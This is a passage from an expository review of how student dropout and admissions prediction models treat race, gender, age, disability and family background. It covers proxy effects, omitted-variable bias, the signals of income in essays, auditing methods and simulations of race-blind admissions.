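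None of these changes affected overall accuracy much. Bird and colleagues measured it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen student who succeeded has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who did not. The AUC was almost identical with and without race, even in the course model, where race changed who would be flagged. A vendor that reports only the AUC could miss this effect.

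Better information about students also reduced bias more than adding race did. The bias was more than twice as large among first-term students, who have no college record, as among returning students. Black students in Virginia were more likely to be in their first term, which accounts for some of the overall gap. The models also predicted Black students' outcomes a little less accurately. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for racially minoritised students in national data. Bird and colleagues found little evidence that the cause was the smaller number of Black students in the data or the courses and programmes those students chose. They suggest adding high school transcripts or surveys of new students.

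### Two opposite movements, both called fairer

Yu and colleagues count it as an improvement when a model given these attributes lowers the risk ranking of groups that leave more often. Bird and colleagues count it as an improvement when their course model raises the predicted risk of Black students, so that more of them would get help. The two studies therefore approve of opposite changes, even though their conclusions could both be read as saying that including the attributes is fairer.

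Part of the disagreement is about what a flag does. A lower risk ranking spares disadvantaged students some stigma if advisers treat a flag as a judgment on ability, but it can deprive them of support if a flag brings tutoring or a grant. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 17.9% of residential first-in-family students left, compared with 13.5% of others, and the model given protected attributes ranked the first-in-family students slightly lower for help.

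Whether a model appears biased also depends on the measure used. In the Virginia course model, the race-blind version flagged a larger share of the Black students who went on to fail than of the white students who did. Earlier researchers had taken such figures to mean that models are too pessimistic about Black students, and Bird and colleagues say they would have concluded the same using those measures. But unequal base rates alone can produce such a gap, and Black students had a lower completion rate. Among students with the same score, the model was too optimistic about Black students. Comparing students with the same score is more useful to a college deciding who gets the last place on an adviser's list.

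Both aware models could have become better calibrated. An aware model lowers a group's predicted risk if the group's members did better in the past than their other features suggested, and raises it if they did worse. Residential first-in-family students may have done better than their other features suggested, and Black students in Virginia may have done worse. Yu and colleagues did not report calibration by group, so their results cannot confirm this. A rise or fall in a group's predicted risk is not enough to show that the model has become fairer.

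### Tests at other universities

Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023), in *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?*, compared dropout models with and without protected attributes, using three years of data from one programme at a large Australian university. Including the attributes made only a marginal difference to accuracy and fairness. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on how closely an attribute is related to the outcome and how heavily the model relies on it. This is consistent with the Virginia findings, where race had a substantial weight in one model and almost none in the other.

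Any single comparison also depends on technical choices unrelated to the attributes. To account for this, Tang, Harvey and colleagues (2025) built 6,912 versions of a model that predicts whether first-year students at a US public research university will return. Their paper, *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis*, uses a method that runs every combination of a set of reasonable choices. They varied eleven choices, including the type of model, the treatment of missing data and whether to include race and sex.

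Tang and colleagues found that including race made no visible difference to the AUC but did affect fairness between racial groups, which they measured by the largest gap in either of the two error rates. In some versions this gap was about 0.1 smaller without race, so they narrowly favoured leaving it out. Their result suggests the opposite of the Virginia course model's result, though the two teams measured fairness differently.

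The 0.1 figure is uncertain because so few students left. About 98% returned, so the roughly 100,000 records contained only about 2,000 leavers, and no more than about 600 of them would have been in the test data. That leaves some racial groups with so few leavers that a handful of students could change an error rate considerably. Running thousands of versions on the same students does not solve this problem.

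Other modeling choices mattered more than including race. Balancing the data by discarding most of the students who returned lowered the AUC by 0.2 to 0.25 in most versions. It also made the errors more equal between racial groups, probably because the model now predicted poorly for all of them. A college that compared models only by the gap between groups might therefore have chosen the worst one.

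A high school study shows that protected attributes can make some models less accurate. In *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts*, Pan and Zhang (2024) removed gender and race from five types of model fitted to a national US survey of ninth graders. Four barely changed. The logistic regression caught 60% of dropouts, up from 49%, but it also wrongly flagged 25% of the students who stayed, up from 22%. A neural network fitted to the same survey did not improve, so the result probably has more to do with the fitting method than with gender or race.

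### What is known about each attribute

Most of these experiments add or remove several attributes together, so they cannot isolate the effect of each one. The evidence is best for race, because Bird and colleagues and Tang and colleagues each varied it on its own. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (2023) found demographic data in 28 of 62 papers, most often gender, age, prior education and ethnicity.

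Age may be the most useful of the attributes for prediction, but it is among the least tested. When Bird and colleagues fitted a separate course model for each race in Virginia, age was the second most important feature for white students and the tenth for Black students. In EAB's Milwaukee model, age had a high impact late in a degree. Yu and colleagues kept age in their blind model, as did Pan and Zhang, so neither comparison shows how removing it would affect predictions. At the Ontario college that McConvey and colleagues studied, students of traditional college age were among those flagged most often, so older students are not always the ones flagged.

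The clearest evidence on gender comes from how the rankings of Yu and colleagues changed. In the online programmes, 49.5% of men left, compared with 40.7% of women, but the aware model moved men down the risk list by an average of 88 places. Other features partly revealed gender, which limits what a university achieves by deleting it. Tang and colleagues included sex in half of their 6,912 versions but did not publish a comparison of the two halves. Older records usually have only two gender categories, so the studies provide almost no evidence about non-binary students.

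The evidence is thinnest for disability. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues compared models with and without it. In *Rashomon effect in Educational Research*, Kuzilek and Cavuş (2024) predicted results in four courses at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, using only six background features: declared disability, age, gender, region, previous education and the deprivation of the student's home area. Area deprivation and previous education mattered most. This does not show that disability is unimportant, since the models had data only on disabilities that students had declared. The study also covered only students who finished a course with a result, so it could not test whether disability helps to predict who withdraws.

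Kuzilek and Cavuş also found that the importance of these features varied between courses and between models of similar accuracy. They built 424 models for each course and compared those that came close to the best. One of these could rely on a feature that another barely used. A vendor's list of "high impact" features therefore describes the model the vendor chose, and may be a poor guide to what affects students.

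Results for first-in-family students differed between residential and online students at the same university. First-in-family residential students left at a higher rate than other residential students, and the aware model lowered their risk ranking. Among online students, the two groups left at almost the same rate, and the aware model slightly raised the ranking of first-in-family students. Tang and colleagues included first-in-family status among their basic features but did not vary it as one of their eleven choices. Whether it improves a retention model on its own remains largely untested.

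All these attributes probably matter less once a model has detailed academic records. In *Predicting students' performance in online courses using multiple data sources* (2021), general demographic features scored 0–2% for importance, while academic features scored 99–100%. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the conflicting results on accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that race substantially improved predictions of college grades, but they used far fewer other features than Yu and colleagues did. If so, these attributes are most likely to help before a student has any college grades.

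Most of the evidence comes from the United States. A chapter published by the OECD describes research on algorithmic bias in education as extremely focused on that country. Racial categories, student funding and students' reasons for leaving differ in other countries, so these effects may be larger or smaller there.

### The argument over including them anyway

If the attributes hardly change accuracy, including them needs another justification. Yu and colleagues argue that models should reflect the structural inequalities that make university harder for some groups, and that deliberately excluding protected attributes can amount to a "colorblind" ideology that preserves the status quo. A model that uses only grades and attendance may lead staff to blame a student's behaviour for problems caused by poverty or discrimination.

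Baker and colleagues acknowledge that risk but think including race can make it worse. An adviser who sees that race contributed to a student's score may attribute the score to the student's culture or family values and stop looking for problems in the university. Neither side has measured what advisers conclude. Baker and colleagues propose testing advisers' beliefs before and after several months of using such a system, and recording the reasons for their decisions.

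They also object that when an attribute overlaps with a factor that staff can change, the model may shift weight from that factor to the attribute. For example, a model that includes homelessness may predict graduation better but give less weight to attendance.

An attribute's weight also stays the same when a student's circumstances improve. If a college introduces good support for Black students, their grades may rise, but the model will keep applying the same penalty for race. Baker and colleagues call this a form of "demographic destiny". Refitting the model every year would reduce the problem, though new outcomes take years to arrive if the model predicts six-year graduation.

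The past outcomes may be biased. Baker and colleagues describe a 2013 paper in which Wolff and colleagues reported that an unnamed demographic feature improved predictions of course grades. Wolff's team said, when questioned after their conference talk, that the feature was race. Students from a historically disadvantaged racial group received lower course grades than others with the same assignment marks and participation. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence of biased grading, although a part of the grade missing from the model's data might also explain the gap. If the grading was biased, a model that used race would be more accurate because it had learned the instructors' bias, and warning those instructors that a student was at risk would do little good.

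Broad categories cause further errors. Nearly 40% of the students whom Seattle's schools record as Black or African-American speak a language other than English at home, so a model applies a single weight to families with very different histories. Some groups, such as Native Americans, are often too small in the data for a model to estimate a reliable weight. A model can also give a wealthy white student who is failing courses too low a risk score because past students with the same background did well.

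These objections matter more when the attribute has more weight in the model. They have considerable force against the school models Baker and colleagues cite, in which a single demographic feature supplied over a quarter of the predictive power. They have less force against the models of Yu and colleagues, where the attributes moved students by a few places in a hundred at most on average, but the benefit of including the attributes there is just as small. Baker and colleagues conclude that developers should use demographic features sparingly and justify each use. They see less danger when the stakes are low or when students receive the prediction themselves and decide what to do with it.

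For a college with good academic records, leaving the attributes out will usually reduce accuracy only slightly, which favours Baker and colleagues' position as a starting point. But the college should still check the scores by group, because some of the students most likely to fail would have missed out on support under the Virginia course model's race-blind scores. Finding this problem required knowing the students' race, even though the model did not use it. Bird and colleagues point out that a college can run most of their checks without access to a vendor's model, as long as it has the raw scores, the students' later outcomes and each student's group.

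## Does removing an attribute remove its influence?

Removing an attribute usually removes only part of its influence. A model blind to race, age and family background gives the same score to two students with otherwise identical records. But training fits the weights on the remaining features to past outcomes, and those weights shift to make up for a missing attribute that helped predict the outcomes. The size of the shift depends on how much the attribute mattered and how closely the remaining features correlate with it.

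### Three meanings of "proxy"

People who object to proxies may have any of three problems in mind, and each needs a different remedy.

A *stand-in* is a feature that a designer includes to infer an attribute, as St George's did with surnames and birthplaces. Neither helps predict whether someone will be a good doctor, so the school could have deleted them without losing useful information.

An *absorbed effect* can arise without anyone intending it. A test score may be a sound measure of academic preparation and belong in the model, yet still get too much weight because the model no longer includes an attribute that is correlated with test scores and predicts the same outcome.

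The last possibility is an *average difference*. Suppose a good grade in calculus raises every student's chance of finishing an engineering degree by the same amount, but schools in poor areas rarely teach calculus. A model that uses the grade will rank students from those schools lower on average, even if it weights the grade correctly. Statistics can't settle whether that is unfair. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* describes an impasse among researchers over how much of such variation is explainable and how much is discrimination, and leaves the choice of sensitive characteristics to people outside the model.

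### How a test score absorbs a missing attribute

Suppose a model predicts first-year college grades, y, from a feature x and an attribute a:

y = k + bx + ga

The attribute usually varies with the feature, and a straight line can summarise how:

a = c + dx + e

Here d is the slope of a on x, and e is the part of a that x does not explain. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

y = (k + gc) + (b + gd)x + ge

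A linear model might predict an outcome from a feature x and a protected attribute a as bx + ga. If a = dx + e, where e is uncorrelated with x, then removing a and refitting the model changes the slope on x from b to b + gd. Economists call the gd term omitted-variable bias. It is zero if the attribute adds nothing to the prediction (g = 0) or does not vary with the feature (d = 0). The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression. Logistic regression and decision trees can also shift weight from a removed attribute to related features, but no formula this simple describes the shift.

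Take an invented college where x is a standardised test score, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a is 1 for first-in-family students and 0 for everyone else. The aware model is:

predicted GPA = 2.0 + 0.50x − 0.20a

First-in-family students are 40% of the total, and their share falls by 25 percentage points for each unit of x, so d is −0.25. Without a, the slope on x becomes 0.50 + (−0.20 × −0.25), or 0.55:

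predicted GPA = 1.92 + 0.55x

The extra 0.05 in the blind model's score coefficient reflects family background, not academic preparation. About 65% of students with a score of −1 are first-in-family, compared with 15% of those with a score of +1, so the blind model treats a low score partly as a sign of being first-in-family. It does this for every low scorer, including those whose parents have degrees. For such a student with a score of −1, the predicted GPA falls from 1.50 in the aware model to 1.37 in the blind one. For a first-in-family student with a score of +1, it rises from 2.30 to 2.47.

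These figures imply that first-in-family students score an average of about 1.04 units lower on the test than other students. The average gap in predicted GPA between the two groups is 0.72 in the aware model, of which 0.52 comes from test scores and 0.20 from the direct penalty. In the blind model, the gap is 0.57. Deleting the attribute removed about three-quarters of the direct penalty, and the other quarter remained, through the test score.

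In a linear model, the share of a removed attribute's influence that comes back through the remaining features equals the share of the attribute's variation that those features explain (the R² from predicting it with them). Here that is 26%. Hundreds of features may explain far more, although Yu and colleagues found only gender plausibly encoded in theirs.

Deleting an attribute can also widen a gap. If the −0.20 in the example were +0.20, so that first-in-family students did better than their test scores predicted, the average gap would be 0.32 in the aware model and 0.47 in the blind one. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) consider high school teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. If those students earn better college grades than their letters would predict, only a model that uses race can correct for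 the difference. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess found in a simulation with mortgage data that restricting the inputs to a lender's algorithm sometimes had little effect on price gaps and could even increase them.

### Fitting with the attribute, then scoring without it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to remove an absorbed effect and keep the feature. The university fits the model with the attribute included, so that the test score gets only the weight it earns among students with the same family background. It then scores everyone as if they had the average value of the attribute. In the example that average is 0.40, and the penalty becomes a constant:

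predicted GPA = 2.0 + 0.50x − (0.20 × 0.40) = 1.92 + 0.50x

The university needs to know the family background of past students, but not of the student it is scoring.

| Test score | Aware, first-in-family | Aware, others | Blind, everyone | Pope and Sydnor, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| +1 | 2.30 | 2.50 | 2.47 | 2.42 |

With a single feature, the change in slope does not alter the order of the applicants, but it matters if the university uses a fixed cutoff or the model has other features. Suppose high school grades have a weight of 0.52 and are unrelated to test scores or family background. The weight on test scores is above 0.52 in the blind model and below it in the corrected model, so the two models rank some applicants differently.

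The method does not remove the average difference in test scores, so a gap of 0.52 in predicted GPA remains. If first-in-family students score lower because they went to worse schools, the corrected model still predicts lower GPAs for them as a result.

It also makes the scores less well calibrated. On average, first-in-family students at this college would earn 0.12 less than the corrected model predicts, and other students 0.08 more. The blind model's average errors are smaller, at 0.09 and 0.06. The larger errors may be acceptable in admissions, where a university may not want to reject people because their parents lack a degree. In a retention model, they could mean failing to offer help to students who need it.

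Pope and Sydnor tested the method on data from a US system that directs unemployed people to job-search services. They report that it can eliminate proxy effects while predicting better than a model that excludes contentious features such as zip codes. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the Iowa Law Review, list a similar requirement as one possible remedy for proxy discrimination by AI. Firms would have to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

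The correction fails when a feature predicts differently in each group. Suppose each unit of test score adds 0.60 to the GPA of most students but only 0.35 to that of first-in-family students, who make up 40% of the total. Scoring everyone at the average value of a gives a slope of 0.50, which is too low for one group and too high for the other. This slope also changes with the mix of students, and would be 0.55 if only 20% were first-in-family. Using the right slope for each student would mean treating students differently based on the attribute, which the method was meant to avoid.

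In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) studied several of the Ivy-Plus colleges (the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). An extra 100 SAT points predicted a first-year GPA 0.10 higher for students from underrepresented racial groups and 0.11 higher for others. With slopes that close, the correction would work well. It would be riskier in the Virginia course models, where age was far more important for white students than for Black students.

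### How much of the SAT's weight comes from family background?

The University of California stopped considering SAT scores in 2020, and in 2026 a group of its faculty signed open letters asking it to consider them again. The Berkeley economist Rothstein (2026) disputes much of their case in *University of California admissions and the SAT*, arguing that the SAT predicts college grades largely because it measures family income. If prediction were enough to justify using a feature, a university could also score applicants on the value of their parents' car or their knowledge of lacrosse. In the formula above, b is about zero for such features, and all their weight comes from gd.

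One way to test the claim is to predict college grades with and without information on students' backgrounds and see how far the SAT's weight falls. The 1990s figures below come from *College performance predictions and the SAT* (Rothstein, 2004), the 2015 figures from a University of California task force, and the Ivy-Plus figures from Friedman and colleagues. The studies use different scales, so only the percentages are comparable.

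| Students | Information added | SAT weight | Change | Weight on high school grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, 1990s | Race, school demographics | 0.906 → 0.725 | −20% | 0.583 → 0.604 |
| University of California, 2015 | First-in-family status, income, school test scores, campus, major | 0.38 → 0.34 | −11% | 0.22 → 0.34 |
| Ivy-Plus, 2017–2023 | Race, gender, income, other admissions data | 0.166 → 0.105 | −37% | 0.105 → 0.097 |
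| Ivy-Plus, 2017–2023 | The same, plus the high school attended | 0.166 → 0.099 | −41% | 0.105 → 0.154 |

In all of these studies, part of the SAT's weight reflects family background, but the SAT keeps between three-fifths and nine-tenths of its weight after controls for background are added. The largest drop, 41%, overstates the role of background because the Ivy-Plus controls also include whether the student was a recruited athlete or applied early.

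Rothstein gets larger numbers by dividing the SAT's weight by the weight on high school grades. That ratio fell by 23% in the 1990s data and 42% in the 2015 data. For the Ivy-Plus students, Rothstein reports a 62% fall, though the coefficients in the brief give 59%. In the 2015 data, however, most of the change came from an increase in the weight on high school grades. In the Ivy-Plus data, that weight increased only once the model accounted for which high school each student attended, probably because an A means different things at different schools. This is a good reason to compare applicants' grades with those of their classmates, but it is weak evidence of how far the SAT is a proxy for income.

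Friedman and colleagues also found that disadvantaged students did not do better at college than their scores predicted, which they would have done if the test understated their preparation. Among students with an SAT score of 1400, those from underrepresented racial groups had a first-year GPA 0.11 lower than others, after controls. For students from disadvantaged high schools, the difference was 0.03, within the margin of error. At these colleges, a model that used race to predict grades would therefore predict lower grades for underrepresented students than one that did not. College grades may themselves reflect obstacles that students meet after they arrive, so we cannot conclude from this result that the students had less ability.

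Evidence from a wider range of colleges also suggests that the SAT measures more than background. *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Grade Relationships* examined 143,606 students at 110 colleges and two other datasets, and found that the SAT added predictive information in all of them. These studies are limited because they have college grades only for students who enrolled. A student admitted with a low score probably had some other strength, which can make the score look less important than it would be among all applicants.

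### What application essays reveal

A university that drops the SAT still holds other data that reflect applicants' family background. In *AI and Holistic Review*, Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2020) tried to predict applicants' gender and household income from their essays alone, using 283,676 essays by 93,136 applicants to a selective US public university system. A logistic regression based on word counts identified the writer's gender correctly for 77% of essays, against a baseline of 58% from always guessing the more common gender. It placed household income on the correct side of the median, about $43,000, for 66% of essays, against 50% by chance.

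The researchers call this high accuracy, but the model was wrong about income for one essay in three. They also left out applicants who reported incomes below $10,000, which improved the results. Many of those reported incomes looked like mistakes. All the applicants identified as Latinx, so the study could not test how well essays reveal race, but it does show that the signals of gender and income were not merely differences between racial groups.

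Some of the words were close to explicit statements of gender. Women used "softball" 41.5 times as often as men, and "latina" 39.3 times as often. Hints of income were weaker and more scattered. Applicants below the median income used "undocumented" 6.5 times as often as those above it, while higher-income applicants wrote more about scouting, rowing and Switzerland. A university could blank out "latina" or "daughter", but removing every hint of income would remove much of what applicants say about their lives.

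In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021) compared essays with the SAT. They analysed about 240,000 essays by 60,000 applicants to the University of California in November 2016. Software sorted the essays' content into 70 topics and measured 89 features of style, such as the use of commas and long words.

| Predictor | Share of variation in household income explained |
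|---|---|
| SAT score | 12% |
| Essay style | 13% |
| Essay topics | 16% |
| Topics and style together | 17% |

The essays therefore carried slightly more information about income than the test that critics call a wealth test. By the R² rule above, if a linear model used only household income and these essay features, the essay features would reproduce about 17% of income's direct effect after the university deleted income.

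Together, the essays' topics and style also explained 53% of the variation in SAT scores, and the link persisted among applicants with similar incomes. Applicants with high scores wrote more about seeking answers and human nature, and those with low scores wrote more about time management. An essay feature can therefore be a valid predictor and also reveal income. The 2021 study had no data on college grades, so it cannot show how much essay features would help a model predict those grades, or how much they would act as a proxy for income in that model.

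### Inference by language models

*Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (Alvero, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared older and newer methods of extracting information from the same University of California essays. The newer, more powerful methods did not do meaningfully better. The researchers ran the comparison in 2020, before their right to use the data expired, so it did not include today's large language models.

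The researchers also had four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, write more than 100,000 essays in response to the same prompts. They warn that generated text could introduce bias that is hard to separate from other effects. If many applicants now write with such tools, their essays may reveal less about their backgrounds than the 2016 essays did, or reveal it in different ways.

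Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess facts about the US school pupils who wrote about 5,600 essays. It guessed gender for only 8% of them, answering "uncertain" for the rest, but about 92% of its guesses were right. It almost always answered whether English was the writer's first language, and was right 82% of the time. Always answering "native" would have been right 90% of the time, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o clearly beat that rule on only one of the six essay topics, where a quarter of the writers were not native speakers.

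These were argumentative school essays, which reveal less about the writer than a personal statement does. Current models are also much more capable than GPT-4o and may be better at such guesses.

Yang and colleagues then had GPT-4o grade the essays in separate sessions and compared its grades with those of trained human raters. Gender made almost no difference. For non-native writers, GPT-4o's grading errors were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. The identification may not have caused the larger errors, because essays with many unusual constructions might be both easy to recognise as non-native writing and hard to grade accurately.

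### How an auditor can tell whether a model uses what it could infer

An essay that contains the word "softball" was probably written by a woman. The word has no effect on the applicant's score, however, if the admissions model gives it no weight and nothing else in the model depends on it. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson therefore say that a model uses a proxy only if one of its components is closely correlated with the attribute and also influences the output. The essay studies test only the correlation. Alvero and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that they did not examine how admissions officers judged the essays, and they cite fieldwork from about 20 years earlier in which essays had a negligible role in final decisions.

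*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out that finding unequal outcomes, such as a gap in scores between groups, does not establish their cause. The cause matters both for legal arguments and for deciding how to repair the model.

An auditor with access to the model can change one feature of an application and run the model again. If replacing "softball" with "baseball" changes the applicant's score, the model uses that word. Kleinberg and colleagues regard this as a major advantage of algorithms in discrimination cases, since nobody can rerun a human decision with one fact altered. But the test shows only that the word affects the score, and the reason could be legitimate.

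To measure an absorbed effect, the auditor has to refit the model with the attribute included, then score everyone with the attribute set to its average, as Pope and Sydnor do. In the invented college, the test score had absorbed 0.05 of the blind model's 0.57 gap, and the other 0.52 comes from the average difference in test scores. If a feature loses nearly all its weight once the attribute is in the model, it was standing in for the attribute, whether or not anyone intended it. Individual weights can be unstable when many features overlap, so comparing students' scores under the two models is safer.

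An outside auditor usually cannot retrain a commercial language model, but can give it pairs of applications that differ only in a background detail, such as the parents' education, and compare its decisions. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) examines how language models treat socioeconomic factors in admissions. This is closer to testing whether a model uses background than asking it to guess who wrote an essay. Results from invented applications may not apply to real ones, where background affects the whole file.

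The refitting test requires the original training data, the outcome the model predicts and each past student's attribute. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store the data and design choices for this purpose. A university that has only a vendor's scores and its students' attributes can measure the gap in scores between groups, but it cannot work out how much of that gap is an absorbed effect.

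## What happens to an admitted class when race is taken out of the ranking?

A selective college has a fixed number of places, so if a change in its ranking lets one applicant in, it keeps another out. Removing race from the ranking can change who gets in for two reasons. The college may have preferred applicants of some races, and a race-blind ranking ends that preference. Race may also have helped the college interpret the rest of the application, which would matter even to a college that cared only about academic results.

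### Why a college that cares only about grades might use race

The same test score can predict different results in different groups. In their 2019 article, Kleinberg and colleagues compare two applicants with SAT scores of 1,100, one from a wealthy suburb north of Chicago and the other from Englewood, a poor neighbourhood with one of the city's highest homicide rates. They argue that the applicant from Englewood almost certainly needed more effort and persistence to reach that score, and that a model with no information about race or circumstances must treat the two scores as equivalent.

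However, greater effort in the past doesn't guarantee better grades later. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, including race in the model would lower the predicted grades of underrepresented students.

Scores can also be more reliable for one group than for another. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) models a college that knows more about applicants from privileged backgrounds, for example because it is familiar with their schools and the teachers who write their letters. The college can correct for a group's scores being too low on average, but generally not for their being less precise.

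Suppose two equally large groups have the same distribution of academic skill, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The college sees a signal for each applicant, equal to skill plus a random error. The variance of the error is 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B. The best prediction shrinks the signal towards the average:

predicted skill = signal / (1 + error variance)

An applicant with a signal of 2 has a predicted skill of 1.6 in group A and 1.0 in group B. An aware college that admits everyone with a predicted skill above 1.25 takes 8.1% of group A and 3.9% of group B. A blind college that fills the same number of places by ranking on the signal alone takes 3.8% of group A and 8.1% of group B, because group B's signals have larger errors and more of them are extreme. The aware college's class has a higher average skill, 1.62 against 1.51, but fewer than half as many students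 from group B.

The aware college would benefit more from better information about group B than from ignoring group membership. If every applicant also took a test with an error variance of 1, the college would admit 6.3% of group B and 8.5% of group A at the same standard. Garg and colleagues add that a test requirement excludes applicants who can't get to a test, so whether it helps a disadvantaged group overall depends on how many of its members it keeps from applying.

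### The simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the value of race as a predictor with data from a national survey of US students who were in eighth grade in 1988. They predicted college grades from students' high school records and simulated a college choosing among them. They used a model that included race (the aware model), one that left it out (the blind model), and a third whose inputs they had adjusted so that Black and white students had the same average on every high school measure.

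The simulated college ranks Black and white applicants on separate lists and decides how far down each list to go. Admitting more Black students means going further down their list, which raises the share of the class with poor grades. The researchers counted a grade average below 2.75, roughly a B-minus, as poor. If the college holds the share of such students at about 14%, the class it can admit differs by model:

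| Model | Black students as a share of the class |
|---|---|
| Blind | about 7% |
| Adjusted inputs | about 11% |
| Aware | about 19% |

The aware model's gain has to come from ordering the applicants within each list more accurately, so that the college finds more of the Black applicants who will earn good grades. Adding points for Black applicants would not produce this gain, because adding the same number to everyone on a list leaves their order unchanged. The paper concludes that a college that wants a more diverse class should keep the most accurate predictions, including those that use race, and set different thresholds.

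Even with the "blind" model, the simulated college uses race to divide applicants into two lists. The simulation therefore compares two ways of predicting grades for a college that can choose the racial composition of its class. US colleges can no longer do this, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

The data also limit how far the result applies. The students applied more than thirty years ago and went to many different colleges, where the same grade average could reflect very different work. The models had few features besides high school results, so race had more room to improve the predictions. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, the SAT predicted grades almost equally well for underrepresented students and others, so a model that uses race would probably reorder applicants much less there.

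### A ranking trained on past admissions decisions

Lee and colleagues studied how a highly selective, engineering-focused US university ranks applications for reading. The university had used test scores to decide which applications to read first. After it made the tests optional in 2020, it switched to scores from a machine learning model. Two people still read every application, but the researchers assume the order matters because the class can fill up before staff reach equally good applicants further down. They based this assumption on conversations with the admissions office and could not measure the effect.

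Their data covered 59,833 applications over four years. They trained a model on the first three years and tested it on the 15,540 applicants from the fourth. The university admitted 5% of those applicants and put 16% on its waiting list. The model used gradient-boosted trees, the same method as Yu and colleagues, to predict whether the university would admit each applicant. It used 302 raw features from the application form, but not transcripts or recommendation letters.

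The researchers then removed different sets of features, refitted the model and looked at the top fifth of the ranking, which the admissions office wants to read first. "Underrepresented minority" means applicants who are Black, Latino, Native American or Pacific Islander. The researchers used an application fee waiver as a proxy for low income.

| Applicants | Underrepresented minority | Low-income | First-in-family | Admitted or waitlisted |
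|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 16% | 32% | 20% | 21% |
| Top fifth, all features | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Top fifth, without intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| Top fifth, without race | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Top fifth, without race, sex, citizenship, income, parental education or school type | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

Removing race from the ranking cut the underrepresented minority share of the top fifth of applicants from 53% to 20%. Removing intended major barely changed that share, even though major also affects an applicant's chances because popular majors have limited space.

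Academic measures changed little. Among applicants in the top fifth who submitted test scores, the average score rose from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, about the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The share whom the university had actually admitted or waitlisted rose from 47% to 49%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the change makes the top group much less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit.

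The size of the fall mostly reflects what the model was trained to predict, which was decisions the university made when it could consider race. In the test year, 51% of the students it admitted were from underrepresented minorities, which implies an admission rate of about 16% for those applicants and 3% for everyone else. Like GRADE, the model copied the preferences in past decisions, whether or not race helps to predict how applicants would do at the university. Removing race therefore removes both the preference and any information race carries about later performance, and the study can't separate the two effects because it has no college grades.

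When race was removed, about 25% of underrepresented applicants ranked in the top fifth, compared with 19% of other applicants. The figures were about 65% and 11% when the ranking included race. Part of the university's earlier preference may have survived through features correlated with race. When the researchers also removed income, parental education and the other background features, 15% of underrepresented applicants ranked in the top fifth.

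Lee and colleagues say that training a model on race-conscious decisions might break the new rules, because the model could continue affirmative action. They reran the analysis with a model that predicted whether the university would admit or waitlist an applicant, because the waiting list seemed to depend less on race. With race included, this model put fewer underrepresented applicants at the top, and removing race still reduced their share.

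### How much of the ranking is chance

Lee and colleagues also tested how stable each applicant's position was. They refitted the model 1,000 times, each time on a random resample of the training data, and counted how often each applicant reached the top fifth. They called a result consistent if about 97.5% of the models produced it.

| | Aware model | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top fifth | 9% | 5% |
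| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Depends on the resample | 31% | 42% |

In any one version of the aware model, more than half of the top 20% of applicants are people whom many other versions would have left out. Without race, that share rises to about three-quarters, probably because race strongly predicted the university's past decisions and the blind model relies instead on many weaker signals that vary more between samples. Black applicants' results, however, became slightly more consistent without race, because more of them were reliably outside the top 20%.

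Instability in the rankings is a reason not to treat a small difference in rank as a difference in merit, but it does not show that the model that uses race is better. The researchers also tried ranking applicants by their most advanced mathematics course and then by test score. This method gives the same result every time, but the university had admitted or waitlisted only 37% of the applicants in its top fifth. A college could reduce the instability without using race by averaging the scores from many versions of the model.

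Limited places make admissions decisions hard to predict in another way, as Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) show in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*. Suppose a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists, and gives any leftover places to bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department may admit that cellist and a violinist it would otherwise have rejected, and turn away two bassists whose applications have not changed. A model that scores each applicant separately cannot reproduce such decisions. In data from New York City's high schools, Dong and colleagues found that predictions got worse as the applicant pool became less like the one in the training data. The rankings of Lee and colleagues have the same weakness if the university was trying to build a balanced class.

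### Large effects at a small number of colleges

One engineering-focused university can't represent US higher education. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025), in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, used profiles that about 535,000 applicants posted on an online service, covering admissions from 2012 to 2020. They fitted a logistic model of who got in, with separate weights for each of five college tiers. To simulate race-blind admissions, they set the weights on race to zero, which treats every applicant as white, and adjusted each college's cutoff to keep the expected number of admitted students the same.

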